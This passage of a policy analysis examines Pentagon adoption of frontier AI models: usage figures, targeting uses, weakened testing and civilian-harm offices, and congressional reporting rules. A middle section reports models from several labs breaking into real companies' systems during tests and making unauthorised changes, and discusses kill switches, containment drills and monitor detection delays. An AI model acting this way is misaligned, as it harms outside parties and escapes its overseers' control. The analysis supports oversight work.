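The user counts for GenAI.mil appear to be running totals. In early February an official told DefenseScoop that the platform had had 1.1 million "unique users" to date, and in June the Department of Defense wrote that more than 1.6 million staff "have used" it. Someone who tried it only once, in December, would still be counted. Other sources have made stronger claims. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* describes 1.5 million *daily* users. In February, OpenAI's *Bringing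 ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) called it a platform "used by 3 million" people, roughly the whole workforce.

The prompt total makes daily use on that scale implausible. There were about 60 working days from early February to the end of April. If the 1.1 million people already counted had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have sent about 66 million, more than the 57 million the platform had handled since it opened. That total averages 44 prompts for each of the 1.3 million users, or about two a week for someone who joined at the start. A small group of heavy users may have sent most of the prompts.

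Even an accurate count of regular users would not show whether the answers were right, whether anyone checked them or what the staff used them for. The count also excludes all the classified work that the May agreements cover. DoD could learn more by tracking how many people return each week and how often reviewers have to correct documents written with the model's help.

Officials who use the platform gave Vincent mixed reviews in September. One was enthusiastic and refused to see any product from the team that had not been through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn, which is a reasonable aim, but such a rule adds users whether or not the tool helps them. Another complained that they could not build agents, connect other software to GenAI.mil or use it in an email inbox.

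That complaint is hard to reconcile with DoD's claim that staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. DoD and the official may mean different things by "agent". DoD might count a saved set of instructions for a recurring task, while the official probably wanted a program that acts in other software. CDO Magazine's figure of 870,000 is for agent sessions rather than agents, so one popular agent could account for thousands of them. Two anonymous officials can't represent 1.7 million people, but their remarks suggest what DoD should ask in a survey.

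Michael said troops using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than both. He gave no test results, and he had strong reasons to present the change of supplier as a success. Users notice speed immediately, but they may not discover for months that a model missed a detail in an intelligence report.

### Models in military operations

The public learns how the military uses models in operations largely from the press. The most specific claim is the *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. Hegseth's order banning Claude allowed up to six months to phase it out, so use in March did not necessarily break the order, although The Intercept describes it as happening despite the ban. To judge the use, an inspector would need to know what the officers saw, how long they took and how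 many suggestions they rejected.

The provider may not know how its tools are used either. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see DoD's prompts. If a provider cannot see prompts, its statement that it knows of no misuse is weak evidence, because it would say the same if misuse were common.

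The Intercept also cites a *New York Times* report from August 24 on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software running on NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA is one of the eight companies with a classified agreement, but the use of its chips in a drone does not show that a frontier model chose the target. An inspector would have to find out which software chose the target and who supplied it.

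In July, Warren asked DoD whether it uses AI at any stage of target selection, which tools it uses and how it checks their output for accuracy. She also asked whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, and whether the eight agreements allow surveillance that collects information on people incidentally. These are good questions for an inspector because most of them have factual answers that somebody in the department should already know.

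### Auditors, testers and civilian-harm staff

Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, are well placed to do this checking because they can examine classified records and do not work for the office that bought the model. In June 2023, GAO found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. That audit came before the first frontier model contracts, so it can't show whether anyone is following their terms. A later auditor could start by checking whether the guidance now exists and whether the contracts of 2025 and 2026 followed it.

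In section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress gave DoD until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Developers release new frontier models many times a year, so many of the versions in use today will be out of use by then. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in DoD use it in a year, so the mandatory assessments could miss a targeting tool with 200 users, even though an error in it could do far more harm than one in a popular writing assistant.

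The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the programmes that develop them. Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half in May 2025. DoD has since asked Congress to cut its budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A Senate committee wants the same office to ensure that autonomous and AI systems work against adversaries who adapt. The armed services could do more of the testing themselves, but they would then be judging systems they want to field.

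Civilian-harm staff matter because they investigate strikes afterwards. A DoD instruction from December 2023 sets out how the department should reduce and respond to civilian harm. In March 2025, news outlets reported that DoD planned to close both its main office for this work and a specialist centre. An inspector should find out how many investigators remain and whether they can see what a model recommended before a strike. With fewer investigators, DoD will record fewer mistakes even if its models make just as many.

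### Models that entered real systems during tests

The most revealing evidence about providers in 2026 came from failures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's case came first. By July 23, President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring it and lawmakers were proposing new controls, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

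Much of what is known about causes concerns the test environments. Fortune (2026) reported that a contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. *The Indian Express* reported that a Google model had also entered real companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies*, September 2026).

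Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Closing the connection would have prevented these break-ins without changing how the models reasoned about what was real.

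OpenAI had another problem in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI set out the rules it now follows:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access.
- The company's strongest models continually test the containment.
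- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the work is safe.
- OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

The 35-second limit is useful because an outsider could test it in a drill. But it covers only the time after somebody gives the order to stop the model. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Representative Lieu's website, says that OpenAI's models went unchecked for four days in the earlier incident. The piece argues for new legislation and is not a neutral account. If the figure is right, the delay in noticing was thousands of times longer than the 35 seconds now allowed for stopping the model. OpenAI could make its assurance much stronger by publishing how long its monitors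 take to detect a planted violation.

An agency's contracts should provide for someone to try to break out of the finished system, because a statement that a model is isolated describes what engineers meant to build. A classified network has no link to the public internet, which removes the route these models took. But it contains other real systems, which a model could damage if it treats them as part of an exercise.

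The agency should also check where the provider's new rules apply. OpenAI's rules cover its own training, evaluation and release decisions, and its system for stopping jobs may not be connected to a copy of the model on DoD's network. DoD would need its own way to stop the model, a time limit for doing so, and regular drills.

The companies deserve some credit for coming forward, but an agency can't always rely on that. A company with a large contract at stake has a reason to decide that a minor incident isn't worth reporting. A contract can remove some of that discretion by listing the events the company must report and the deadline for each.

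### What Congress has asked and what the law requires

Some oversight happens in private. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Such meetings can inform legislators about risks, but they give outsiders nothing to compare with later behaviour.

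The letters that Mark Warner and five other senators sent to AI companies in March set a better pattern. The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by April 3. Besides asking about contract limits, they asked whether the companies had trained or tested their models for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance, and requested the results. They also asked how a cleared engineer who saw misuse could alert executives without clearances, when a company would tell Congress about unlawful use, and whether its contract limited its right to do so. If a contract prevented a company from telling Congress, Congress would lose one of the few witnesses outside DoD.

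Warren's letter to DoD asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. She had already written to the department in March. A letter from individual senators has no legal force, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena or withhold money if it has enough votes.

Congress is better placed to check practice where the law already requires reporting. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires DoD to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must describe the system, explain the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that DoD does not have to send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

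Under earlier laws, DoD must also report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and brief the committees within 30 days of changing the directive. If DoD met President Trump's September 3 deadline for rewriting the directive, it had to brief the committees by early October. A report on DoD's policy for advanced AI is due on January 31, 2027. According to Lawfare, the intelligence agencies must separately track the effectiveness and safety of their AI.

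Congress may add more in the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which was still unfinished in December. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still a committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 8 each chamber released a new version, but differences remained (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026).

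Besides the House subcommittee's incident-reporting programme, the summer drafts included two Senate committee proposals that would help an inspector. One would require a central record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The other would require autonomous systems to keep the data and logic behind each choice of target. The December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the availability of the operational test office's annual reports. None of these proposals binds DoD until a final bill containing it becomes law.

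Two separate bills would go further. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. A company with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days. It would also have to certify every 90 days that its information was still accurate.

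These deadlines are short, but the seven days would start only when the company discovers that a problem is "material", so a company could take three weeks to decide and still report on time. The regulations could prevent this by listing events that are always material, such as a model gaining access to a network outside its test. They should also specify whether the $100 million threshold covers a provider that supplies DoD only through a partner.

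The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), the other bill, which Gillibrand introduced in June, focuses on evidence before deployment. For uses such as target recommendation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that DoD had completed realistic tests and a legal review, documented known failures and set up logs good enough for an investigation. DoD would then normally notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first use, naming the people accountable for the system. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after first use. An inspector could use these requirements as a checklist without waiting for the bill to pass.

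### What the government could publish

The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for redactions when it released more than 400 pages of contract papers to The Intercept. Both grounds are legitimate, since a list of missions would help a foreign intelligence service and a competitor could use a company's technical plans. But each redaction should depend on the particular fact being withheld. A sensible test is whether that fact would let an enemy, a competitor or a dishonest insider do something they can't do already.

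The contractual limits on use pass this test. OpenAI has published extracts from its own, and an adversary gains nothing from knowing that DoD may not track Americans. The list of what runs on each platform is no more sensitive, since Michael has told reporters which models Maven's users have. DoD could also publish how many logs its reviewers read in a year, how many breaches they found and how many waivers it issued. Congress already requires the waiver notices to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, so it evidently thought DoD could explain a waiver without revealing secrets.

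Some of the redacted oversight terms could probably be disclosed safely as well. DoD could say whether OpenAI's staff can read logs and whether its classifiers can block a request. A foreign government could do little with either fact, and people who know somebody reviews the logs may be more careful. The classifiers' settings should stay secret, because an insider who knew which score triggers an alert could try to stay below it. The same applies to prompts, test questions and unfixed weaknesses.

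Error rates are harder to publish safely. If a model often mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a missile launcher, an enemy could use that knowledge to waste American weapons or cause a massacre for propaganda. DoD could give the details to the committees and publish only who tested the system, when, and whether it passed.

The government's best reply is that facts that are harmless alone can reveal secrets when combined. A sudden rise in one command's monthly prompts might reveal that it was preparing an operation. DoD could avoid most of this risk by publishing yearly totals for the whole department several months late. It has already released figures for GenAI.mil more often than yearly, including numbers of users, prompts and uploaded documents. The White House could apply the same test to its framework for reviewing new models. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating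 companies may see that framework.
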